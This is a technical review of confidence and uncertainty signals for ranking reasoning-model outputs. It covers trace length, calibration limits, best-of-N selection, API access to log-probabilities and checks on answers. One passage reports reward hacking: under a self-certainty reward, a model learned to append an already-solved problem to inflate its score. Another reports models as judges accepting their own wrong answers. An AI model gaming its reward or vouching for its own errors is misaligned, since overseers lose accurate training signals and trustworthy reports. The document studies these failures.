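Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested the count itself on six reasoning models and ten datasets. Its average AUROC was within about three points (on a scale of 100) of asking the model how confident it was. For one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B, they also compared it with signals that need more information:

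| Signal | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.728 |
| Count of the 50 words or word pieces where the model is least certain, such as "maybe" | 0.738 |
| Probability of the whole sequence | 0.744 |

Scoring traces by their token probabilities improved on counting tokens by only 0.016. If the sequence probability is the plain product of the token probabilities, it falls with each added token, so it partly measures length.

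Devic and colleagues tested whether a trace's length merely reflects the question's difficulty. They grouped 10,000 mathematics questions by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, and length still did better than chance within each group. But this test still compares different questions, and the ratings may miss what makes a question hard for the model being tested. Length is less dependable for choosing among traces for the same question. Taking the shortest of five traces beat a majority vote in only four of Vilas and colleagues' nine tests.

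Devic and colleagues also conclude that length becomes informative only after reasoning training, but Althoubi's results suggest that this is not true in general. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 in all eight model configurations, and it was highest for Gemma-3-27B, which has had no such training. Althoubi attributes the difference to the answer format. Across benchmarks, length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple choice, which was most of what Devic and colleagues tested.

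Removing the effect of length can eliminate a signal that seems unrelated to it. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging words in a trace had an AUROC of 0.807. Althoubi then ranked the traces by hedging and by length, and subtracted the part of the hedging ranking that the length ranking could predict. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Long traces contain more of most words, which seems to explain nearly all of the original result.

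However, the correction can go wrong. For Gemma-3-12B, the same step lowered the hedging signal's AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, which would make it a strong signal in the opposite direction. This is probably because the model rarely hedges. If nearly every trace has the same hedge count, subtracting even a small multiple of length ranks the traces in reverse order of length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so the reverse ranking would have an AUROC of 0.107, close to the observed 0.148.

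A simpler check is to compare only traces of similar length, preferably for the same question. *U-Space* uses a stronger test, lengthening a trace without adding information that should change the model's certainty. A good score should not change, but the effect of padding depends on how the score combines token values. Very predictable padding raises mean confidence, while it can increase total uncertainty but not reduce it.

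### The ceiling from lucky guesses

On multiple-choice questions, some right answers are guesses, and no signal from the model can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. This limits the pooled AUROC of even a perfect scorer. Althoubi derives the limit by assuming that the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If the chance rate is c, the accuracy a is

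a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c)

Of the right answers, a share K/a comes from knowledge and (1 − K)c/a from luck. A perfect scorer ranks every known answer above every wrong one, which earns full credit. It can do no better than chance when it compares a lucky guess with a wrong answer, which earns half credit. Hence

ceiling = K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options, so c is 0.25 and K = 0.136/0.75 = 0.181. Knowledge accounts for 47% of the right answers and luck for 53%, so the ceiling is 0.47 + 0.265, or about 0.735. Agreement among the model's samples had an AUROC of 0.605 on this benchmark, which is 45% of the way from chance to the ceiling, a better result than it appears when measured against 1. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the same model had an accuracy of 0.733 and its ceiling is 0.98, so comparing raw AUROCs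 across the two benchmarks makes little sense.

Under the same assumption, no signal can rank candidate traces for a single question if the model guesses afresh in each trace. All traces are correct when the model knows the answer, and when it guesses, no signal can distinguish the correct traces from the wrong ones. The within-question AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, although the pooled AUROC can reach 0.735.

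Real models do not behave quite like this. Two wrong answers from Gemma-3-12B to the same question matched 62% of the time, but if it guessed afresh each time among the three wrong options, they would match only a third of the time. The model might settle on one arbitrary guess per question, in which case the pooled ceiling still applies. Or it might hold definite misconceptions, which a scorer could in principle learn to recognise, and then the true limit is higher. For example, a model that knew 38.6% of the answers and was reliably wrong about the rest would have no lucky guesses and a ceiling of 1, although Althoubi argues that departures from the assumption can only lower the ceiling. The calculated value is therefore not a strict bound, but it is a useful reference point, since all 16 multiple-choice results in the study are at least 0.094 below it.

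### New tasks and new models

A signal that indicates correctness under one model setting can indicate error under another. Althoubi fitted a linear selector on MATH-500 that combined six signals, including the log-probability of the answer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, that signal's coefficient was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. High confidence in an answer therefore raised its score with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on, although the model's weights were identical. One explanation is that a long trace has already committed the model to an answer, so the log-probability of the final tokens mostly reflects how firm that commitment is.

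The evidence for a reversal is only suggestive. Each weight describes what a signal adds once the other five are known, and one of those, agreement, is strongly related to confidence. A signal can have a negative weight and still predict correctness by itself. Althoubi fitted the selector once per model and gives no margins of error. In Qwen3-32B the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.379 with reasoning on and −0.080 with it off.

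Changing the task can have the same effect, although the evidence for this comes from signals tested one at a time. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, the entropy of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME. Both benchmarks are open-ended mathematics problems, so even testing on a task that looks similar may not be enough. The AUROC of trace length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight configurations when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks. Two of those four are multiple choice, where lucky guesses lower the AUROC of any signal, so the change of subject is not the only cause.

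The combined selector's results show why a scorer must be tested on a new task before anyone claims it is an improvement. Its AUROC was on average 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone across all five benchmarks, but 0.0003 lower across the four it was not fitted on.

A scorer moved to another model family may still rank answers correctly even if its scores no longer match the actual accuracy. Althoubi fitted selectors on one family and applied them to another, then measured ranking with AUROC and calibration with expected calibration error. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of being right and the actual accuracy, across groups of answers with similar predicted probabilities.

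| Fitted on | Applied to | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | Olmo-3 | 0.870 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-3 | Olmo-3 | 0.837 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 0.843 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-3 | Qwen3 | 0.728 | 0.142 |

The selector fitted on Gemma-3 ranked Olmo-3's answers nearly as well as Olmo-3's own selector did, but its probabilities were wrong by 34 percentage points on average. A rule such as "accept any answer that scores above 0.9" would therefore need a new threshold for Olmo-3. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking, so it would be affected much less, although the ranking can also get worse, as in the last row.

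### What 30 questions can show

The final step counts right and wrong decisions, so its precision depends far more on the number of questions than on the number of traces. If a method's true accuracy is 70%, its result on 30 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/30), or 8.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 16 points in either direction, compared with about 5 for 300 questions.

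Generating 128 traces for each of the 30 questions gives 3,840 traces. Treating them as independent would shrink the interval to 1.4 points, but they still cover only 30 questions. Althoubi avoids this mistake with a cluster bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the traces of each question drawn, and recalculates the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on which questions were in the test.

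Comparing two methods on the same questions is more sensitive, because only the questions on which they disagree matter. Even so, a test with 30 questions can detect only large gains. If a scorer corrects five of the majority vote's errors and introduces no new ones, chance alone would produce a result at least that one-sided 6% of the time. Getting below 5% takes six corrections and no new errors, a gain of 20 percentage points. None of Chronos's gains over a majority vote was that large.

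Most realistic gains are smaller and come with some losses. Suppose a scorer changes 5% of all answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, for a net gain of three percentage points. By a standard approximation, a test with 600 questions has about an 80% chance of detecting this gain, and a test with 300 questions has about a 50% chance.

### Larger pools and selection pressure

A scorer that works with eight candidates may fail with 512. Suppose one trace in every hundred is a fluent wrong one that scores higher than any correct trace, perhaps because it repeats itself or follows a familiar shortcut. Best-of-N selection fails whenever the pool contains such a trace:

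| Candidates | Chance of at least one such trace |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 512 | 99% |

These traces would barely affect the scorer's AUROC, since they are only 1% of the total. But picking the highest-scoring trace tends to select them, especially from a larger pool. Kang and colleagues saw something similar when ranking by perplexity, where accuracy fell as they went from 8 to 64 candidates.

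Even without such extreme traces, the top trace's score tends to overstate its quality. If a score is the sum of a trace's quality and an unrelated error, the top trace is likely to have both good quality and a favourable error. If quality and error are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top trace's average error is about 1.1 with 10 candidates and 1.8 with 100. Selection still helps, because the top trace's average quality rises by the same amount, but its score overstates its quality more as the number of candidates grows.

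The risk depends on the decision rule. A filter that keeps the top 10% of 512 traces would keep 51, and about five of those would be fluent but wrong, too few to decide the vote by themselves. The test should therefore use the same pool size and rule as the final system. A tester can generate one large pool per question, draw smaller sets from it, and plot accuracy at 8, 64 and 512 candidates. The plot would show any decline before anyone adopts the largest size.

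### Confidence as a training reward

Reinforcement learning applies much stronger selection pressure than choosing among traces a model has already written, because it changes the model so that it writes traces with higher scores. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward. Their method, Intuitor, samples several responses to a question and reinforces those with above-average self-certainty, without checking any answers. They compared it with GRPO, which used the known answers, by training Qwen2.5-3B with each method on the same 7,500 problems from MATH.

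| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO with known answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |

Intuitor nearly matched GRPO on mathematics and did better on programming, which neither method had trained on. Part of the gain probably came from tidier output. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that similar training mainly helped models follow instructions and improved their reasoning only a little.

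Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring every response with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to raise its reward by appending a second problem, already solved, to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. When the current version of the model calculated the scores instead, training remained stable in their runs.

Later studies found that this safeguard does not always last. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer as training reduced the model's uncertainty. Instruction-tuned models gained little. Qwen2.5-Math, a base model trained for mathematics, kept improving throughout.

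He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards that come only from the model. Training on each one raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Accuracy declined most slowly with self-certainty and agreement with the majority vote, but even the most stable settings for majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

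Their explanation is that such rewards strengthen whichever answer the model is already most likely to give. With a majority-vote reward, a full update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a constant. If 60% of the traces for the car question answer 50 km/h, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If each update doubles the odds, three updates raise the share to 75%, 86% and then 92%, leaving at most 8% of traces with the correct answer. In a related experiment, He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, with low uncertainty as the reward. In 22 of 25 cases, the model only became more confident in its first answer, right or wrong.

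*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which accuracy must rise before it falls. A model can begin its response in three ways. The most common is wrong and leads to low confidence, the second is right and leads to medium confidence, and the rarest is wrong and leads to high confidence. Training multiplies their probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), where θ grows as training continues.

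| θ | Wrong, low confidence | Right, medium confidence | Wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |

At first, the right opening becomes more common and the common wrong one becomes less so. Later, the initially rare confident mistake becomes more common than either. A short test during the first phase would therefore make confidence look like a reliable reward.

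When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Intuitor, self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces a similar collapse under majority-vote rewards to wrong majority answers, which became more common before accuracy dropped. Leaving these answers out of training kept accuracy stable, but identifying them requires labels.

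The number of training problems also matters. He, Zuo and colleagues found training stable with up to 128 problems and unstable with 512 or more. Peize Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to parameters that push every answer in the same direction, such as a general preference for one number. These shared parameters receive a training signal from all the problems, while parameters specific to one problem receive only that problem's share. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each, so the shared push has more time to grow, and the model may eventually give the same answer to everything. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented this collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, but the theory's predictions of which runs would fail were no better than always predicting failure.

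To make the reward harder to exploit, Lu and colleagues sort each response's tokens by self-certainty and compare responses on ten windows of 100 tokens, from the most certain to the least. A response beats another if its mean self-certainty is higher in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other responses. Training with this reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks from 39.2% to 46.6% at one checkpoint, but accuracy was down to 45.3% by the end. Intuitor's best was 43.5%. The run lasted only 115 updates, whereas He, Zuo and colleagues' most stable runs collapsed after about 1,000.

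## What access the signals require and where they can be deployed

Someone who downloads a model's weights can record any number the model computes, but a provider's interface limits users to the outputs it returns. For several of the strongest reasoning models of 2026, those outputs don't include token probabilities.

### Five levels of access

| Access | What the user gets for each token | Scores it allows |
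|---|---|---|
| Text only | The token | Trace length, hedging words, agreement among candidates, confidence stated in words |
| Probability of the sampled token | One number | Mean log-probability, perplexity |
| Top-k probabilities | Often up to 20 numbers | Token confidence and the methods built on it, such as DeepConf, Consilience, Chronos and NeuralConf |
| Full distribution | One number per vocabulary token, often over 100,000 | Exact entropy, self-certainty |
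| Hidden states | Thousands of numbers per layer | Latent-Trajectory, StALT, PAIR, reasoning energy |

Papers often call a method "white-box" if it needs more than the text, but these methods require very different levels of access. Yu and colleagues use the term for methods that read the activations of specific layers, which in practice usually requires having the weights. Top-k probabilities don't require the weights. In a forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4.1 nano, a model that OpenAI offers only through its API. Their probabilities are enough to compute token confidence, but not to run a probe, which needs activations.

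For some scores, top-k probabilities can also replace the full distribution. Suppose the top 20 tokens hold 99% of the probability, the 20th has a probability of 0.001, and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. The user can't see how the remaining 1% is divided among the other tokens. That 1% adds 0.07 to the entropy if ten tokens have 0.001 each, and 0.17 if all the other tokens have equal shares, so the user knows the entropy to within about 0.1. But self-certainty averages log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the unseen ones could be arbitrarily low, so the user knows only that it is at least about 4.6.

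Some methods also need control over the input. STEP reads the probabilities of the option letters after each step of a finished trace. The top 20 tokens will usually include all four letters, so STEP doesn't need the full distribution. But the user must have the text of the trace and be able to send part of it back to the same model.

More access does not guarantee a better ranking. On MMLU, the best of three hidden-state formulas that Yu and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.65 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.59 with Llama-3-8B. STEP, which requires less access, reached 0.76 and 0.82, although these figures compare traces for different questions.

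### What OpenAI returns

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that option, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which implies that they can return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off.

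The restriction is older than GPT-6. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another forum thread, quotes an error message for GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In January 2026, *GPT-5.1/5.2* reported that the two models returned log-probabilities with reasoning off, but not when the request also required the answer in a fixed JSON format. Software that uses such a format to extract answers may therefore have to drop the format to get log-probabilities.

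A user could switch reasoning off and ask the model to work step by step in its visible answer, which gives a trace with log-probabilities. But the model then isn't reasoning the way its developers trained it to, and will probably be less accurate on hard problems. A scorer would also need separate testing in this mode, since Althoubi's results suggest that a signal can change direction when reasoning is switched on or off.

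OpenAI also has older models that don't reason before answering. On its model list of 4 October 2026, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had no shutdown date, but GPT-4.1 nano was due to shut down on 23 October.

When reasoning is on, most of the trace is also hidden. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, as of June 2026, customers pay for reasoning tokens but cannot see them. They can request a summary, and an encrypted copy that they can't read but can pass back to the model in later requests. In one sample response from the guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer sees only 14% of the output. Log-probabilities for that visible part would give little information about the rest. Log-probabilities for a summary would measure how predictable the summary was, not how predictable the reasoning was.

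OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens, so a customer can rank candidates by trace length without seeing the traces. Length was one of the stronger simple signals on open-ended mathematics.

### What Google returns

Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* introduced log-probabilities for the sampled token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. The feature later disappeared from newer models, and by April 2026 users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* were reporting that log-probability requests to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had suddenly stopped working.

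In July or August 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the lack of logprobs was a bug, in a thread titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Someone replied that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The thread does not show whether that person works for Google. It also predates Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) released on 13 October.

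Google's documentation is consistent with the reply. In a September 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ* ("Content generation parameters"), the introduction to one group of settings still mentions returning detailed token information, but the only setting in the group is the random seed.

The older Gemini 2.5 models are an uncertain alternative. J_Kvt wrote that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities, but a user in the April thread said 2.5 had stopped returning them too. Since 18 September 2026, Google has also restricted the 2.5 models in its Gemini API to people who were already using them.

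Google hides Gemini's reasoning in much the same way as OpenAI hides its models' reasoning. Developers who request Gemini's thoughts receive summaries, according to the documentation for LangChain, a software library for building on language models. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* described "thought signatures", encrypted representations of the model's reasoning that developers send back to preserve context.

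### Why providers withhold them

A provider can technically record the signals of hidden reasoning, because the model computes a next-token distribution for every token in both the reasoning and the answer. The software developer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026 that a reasoning trace is ordinary text that the model writes before its answer. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, special markers separate the reasoning from the answer, and a program sends the reasoning to its own stream.

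OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about o3 and o4-mini, gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of the models' reasoning. That reason does not explain why OpenAI also withholds log-probabilities for the visible answer. The reply to J_Kvt gave no reason for Google's change. Providers also have a commercial motive, because detailed outputs can help a competitor train a copy of the model.

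OpenAI's policy is different for models that anyone can download. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers should handle GPT-OSS's full reasoning, and notes that the company's hosted models will not offer it "for the time being". Fu and colleagues tested their scores on GPT-OSS, as did Kong and colleagues.

### Storing the signals

For anyone who has the model's weights, the main constraint is storage. Generating 128 traces of 20,000 tokens each for one question produces 2.56 million tokens. Storing 20 probabilities per token at 4 bytes each takes about 205 MB. The table compares this with other choices, using the dimensions of Qwen3-8B for the hidden states and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens for the full distribution.

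| What the software stores | Storage for one question |
|---|---|
| One 4-byte token confidence per token | 10 MB |
| Top 20 probabilities, 4 bytes each | 205 MB |
| Hidden states from one layer, 4,096 values of 2 bytes | 21 GB |
| Hidden states from all 36 layers | 755 GB |
| Full distribution, 4 bytes per probability | 1.5 TB |

For 1,000 questions, storing the top 20 probabilities takes 205 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk, while a single layer of hidden states takes 21 TB.

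Most scorers need far less than this, because the software can reduce the signals as it runs. Zhang and colleagues' Chronos uses one token confidence for each of the last 2,048 tokens, or about 1 MB for 128 traces. Latent-Trajectory averages hidden states over 500-token segments, so a 20,000-token trace yields 40 vectors per layer, and 128 such traces take 42 MB per layer. To compute entropy, the software needs the whole distribution only briefly and can then keep one number.

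A user can also discard the hidden states and recompute them later by running the finished trace through the same model. This is much faster than generating the trace, since the model can process all the tokens in parallel. To match the original states exactly, the software should save the token IDs as well as the text, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. It should also save the model version and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. Finally, it needs the position where the reasoning ends, so that a scorer such as Consilience doesn't mix the reasoning with the final answer.

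### Settings that change the score

The recorded probabilities also depend on whether the serving software saves them before or after applying the sampling settings. One such setting is temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. The table shows how T = 0.5 affects token confidence with k = 3 for three distributions, each with only three possible tokens.

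| Probabilities before temperature | Token confidence before | Token confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.08 | 6.11 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.03 | 3.86 |

Suppose one trace alternates between the first two distributions and another has the third at every step. If the software records the probabilities before applying temperature, the alternating trace has the higher mean confidence, 2.09 to 2.03. If it records them afterward, the other trace has the higher mean, 3.86 to 3.63. The model, text and sampling are the same in both cases.

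Top-p sampling can make token confidence infinite. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95, then sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero. If the software records probabilities after this step and fewer than k tokens remain, token confidence includes the logarithm of zero.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, changes the token probabilities. Even changes that are tiny in absolute terms can affect token confidence, because it gives unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones. With k = 20, if the 19 alternatives to a very likely token all double in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002, token confidence falls by 0.66. By comparison, the mean confidence of correct and incorrect programs differed by only 0.24 in Kong and colleagues' results on hard coding problems.

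Such shifts matter most when scores are compared with a fixed threshold, or when some candidates come from a quantised copy of the model and others from the original. It is safest to calibrate and use the scorer on the same version of the model, with the same serving software and settings.

Customers of hosted models have less control over sampling settings than they used to. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from GPT-6 requests with reasoning on, and Google deprecated both for Gemini on 21 July 2026. Customers can still draw several candidates, but can't adjust how much the candidates vary.

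### Scoring the text with another model

If a provider returns the text but not the probabilities, a user can run the text through a small open model and compute a score from that model's signals, which can be anything from token probabilities to hidden states. This takes one pass per trace.

In the earlier notation, the score changes from f(θ, x, y) to f(θ′, x, y), where θ′ denotes the small model's weights. The new score measures how predictable the text is to the small model, and doesn't directly measure how certain the original model was when it wrote the text. If the original model was uncertain between two approaches but wrote one of them clearly, the small model receives only the clear version. The small model might also give a low score to an advanced but correct step that the larger model predicted easily. On the car problem, both models would probably assign high probability to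 "60 plus 40, divided by 2", so using the small model doesn't protect against the shortcut.

Such a score could still be useful if it passes the tests in the previous section. Kim and Kim replaced the original model's scores with those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and concluded that little was lost, but their figures are too inconsistent to confirm this.

The larger obstacle is that this method needs the reasoning trace. If the provider of a hosted model hides the trace, the user can score only the final answer and perhaps a summary. Two candidates that reach 48 and 50 km/h through different reasoning might then differ by only one sentence in the text the user can see.

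### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Another approach is to use the hidden states once, during training, and have the model write its confidence as text from then on. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (September 2026) does this in four steps:

1. It trains a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states just before the answer, using 10,000 trivia questions with known answers.
2. The model writes 20 traces per question, each stating a confidence from 1 to 100, and the probe scores each trace.
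3. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score. Another model then checks that the wording still fits the number, so that a trace with a confidence of 35 does not also say "definitely true".
4. The researchers fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-14B on the edited traces.

In one example, the model wrongly names York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe scores the trace at 0.665, so the program lowers the confidence from 85 to 66 but doesn't change the answer.

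After training, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 17.8 to 2.4 percentage points on the kind of question used in training, and from 54.2 to 11.3 points on other kinds of factual questions. Anyone who can read the model's answer can use its stated confidence without access to its hidden states.

The probe is weak at ranking candidates for the same question, so one variant labels every trace for a question with the average of the probe's scores over all 20 traces. This further reduced the gap on other kinds of question, to 9.9 points. A model trained this way learns nothing about which of its candidates is better, so its stated confidence is more useful for deciding which questions need a factual check than for choosing between candidates such as 48 and 50.

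The training still requires the weights, so the provider of a closed model could do it but a customer can't. A probe trained on trivia gave poorly calibrated probabilities on mathematics problems, so a model that learned from the probe might need new training for other subjects.

### Who can compute a score and who can check it

A provider can apply any scorer described here to its own models, including their hidden reasoning, and return only the winning answer. It can also stop weak traces early, which requires reading the signals while the model writes. A customer who can't see the signals can still save tokens by sampling no more traces once enough answers agree. Stopping on agreement accounted for most of DeepConf's token savings in Fu and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-32B.

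Customers and outside auditors can't reproduce the provider's ranking. To recompute f(θ, x, y), they would need the scorer f and the weights θ, which the provider doesn't publish, and the trace y, most of which may be hidden. Generating the traces again would not help much, because a different trace has different signals, and Google Cloud warns that even a fixed random seed doesn't guarantee the same output.

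An auditor can still test whether a score works without reproducing it. If the provider returned several scored candidates for each question, the auditor could measure the within-question AUROC on questions with known answers. If the provider returned only the winning answer, the auditor could measure its accuracy but couldn't tell whether the ranking, the model or a hidden factual check was responsible. To confirm that the score comes from the signals the provider describes, the auditor would have to inspect the provider's records or run the scorer on its computers.

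Users who need the signals for their own ranking may have to run an open-weight model. They then give up any lead the best closed models have, and running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware. Researchers have tested most of the scorers covered here only on fairly small models, so users would also need to check whether the gains hold on larger ones.

The alternative is to take a majority vote with a closed model, which needs only the answers. That can be expensive too, because providers charge for hidden reasoning. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, 128 traces of 20,000 tokens would cost about $26 per question. Scorers often improve on a majority vote by only a few points, so an open model with a good scorer could be less accurate than a stronger closed model with a majority vote. It therefore makes sense to test both on the same questions before giving up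 the closed model.

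## Adding factual checks to the ranking

Someone who can check only a few answers can use the ranking to choose which to check first. The ranking then only has to place the right answer near the top, rather than first.

### Check, then answer or abstain

The procedure has four steps:

1. Group the candidates by final answer, counting 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 as the same answer.
2. Order the groups by total score, or by another of the voting rules described earlier.
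3. Check the first group's answer and return it if it passes. If it fails, check the next group's, up to a fixed limit.
4. If none passes, abstain, which may mean handing the question to a person.

In the earlier example of ten traces about a car trip, a weighted vote ranks 50 km/h above the correct answer, 48 km/h. Multiplying the correct average speed by the 5 hours of driving should give the trip's distance, 240 km. An answer of 50 km/h gives 250 km and fails, while 48 km/h gives 240 km and passes. Correcting the vote's mistake this way takes two checks, whereas checking every trace would take ten.

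The check must use something that the trace did not assume. If the model writes a program to verify its own shortcut, the program may compute (60 + 40)/2, run without error and return 50.

### A worked example

Suppose the right answer ranks first on 60% of questions, ranks second on 20% and is missing from the candidates on the other 20%. A check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent of each other and of the ranking. The program checks the top two answers.

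| Position of the right answer | Share of questions | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 57.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Second | 20% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Missing | 20% | 0% | 7.2% | 12.8% |
| Total | 100% | 72.2% | 11.8% | 16.0% |

In the second row, the 4.0% arises because the wrong answer ranked first passes a fifth of the time. In the remaining 16% of questions, the program moves on to the right answer, which passes 95% of the time.

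Without the check, the program would return the top answer every time and be right on 60% of questions. With it, the program answers 84% of questions and gets 86% of those right. It needs 1.35 checks per question on average, because the first answer usually passes.

In this example, a third check would make the results worse. The third answer is always wrong, so checking it would turn a fifth of the abstentions into errors and add no right answers.

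Ranking also helps with a limit that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives for unranked candidates. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, τ the share of right candidates that pass and f the share of wrong ones that pass. If a program returns a random candidate from those that pass, its accuracy on one question can't exceed

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

however many candidates it draws. With p = 0.4 and the pass rates above, the limit is 76%. In the worked example, a first-ranked answer that passes is right 88% of the time, because the ranking raises the share of right answers among those checked first from 40% to 60%.

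### When the check shares the model's mistakes

The example assumes that a wrong answer is equally likely to pass the factual check wherever it ranks. But a wrong answer that comes from a familiar shortcut may both score high and be more likely to pass, especially if the check is another run of the same model.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models judge their own answers to questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average. If the check in the worked example passed wrong answers at that rate, it would be only slightly better than no check. The program would answer 62.5% of questions correctly and 34.6% incorrectly, and leave 2.8% unanswered.

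The models were also biased towards accepting their own errors. Each one judged wrong answers from all six models without being told which model wrote them. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, and found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it.

Having the model solve the question again with its original answer hidden did not remove the problem, since the new attempt repeated the original error in 79.0% of cases. A narrower test worked better. The model identified a visible detail that would distinguish two possible answers, and a fresh copy of the model looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

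Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Using the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and final accuracy barely changed. On the GPQA science questions, where the judges agreed less on wrong answers, nine calls raised final accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

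### What each check can establish

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a calculation | The calculation gives this result | A wrong plan | Very low |
| Running tests on a program | The program works on the tested inputs | Errors on other inputs | Low if the tests exist |
| Proof checker | The formal statement is true | A statement that doesn't match the question | Translation and proof search for each answer |
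| Retrieved source | A source supports the claim | A source that is wrong, outdated or off the point | A search, plus a model call to read the result |
| Trained verifier | A model rates the answer as probably right | Mistakes that the verifier shares | One or more model calls |

A trained verifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to judge answers or steps. Its judgments can also be wrong, so they do not establish facts, although it may contain information that the generating model lacks.

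Fixed tests become less reliable as the generating model improves. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a more thorough set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Language models used as judges seem to have the same problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that stronger models' errors were harder to detect, and that judges accepted fewer right answers on hard problems. Pass rates therefore need to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

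If nobody has written tests, the model can write its own, but *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) points out that these tests may give identical results for a right program and a wrong one. When the model produces no usable tests, the paper's method falls back on an internal signal and picks the program with the highest mean log-probability.

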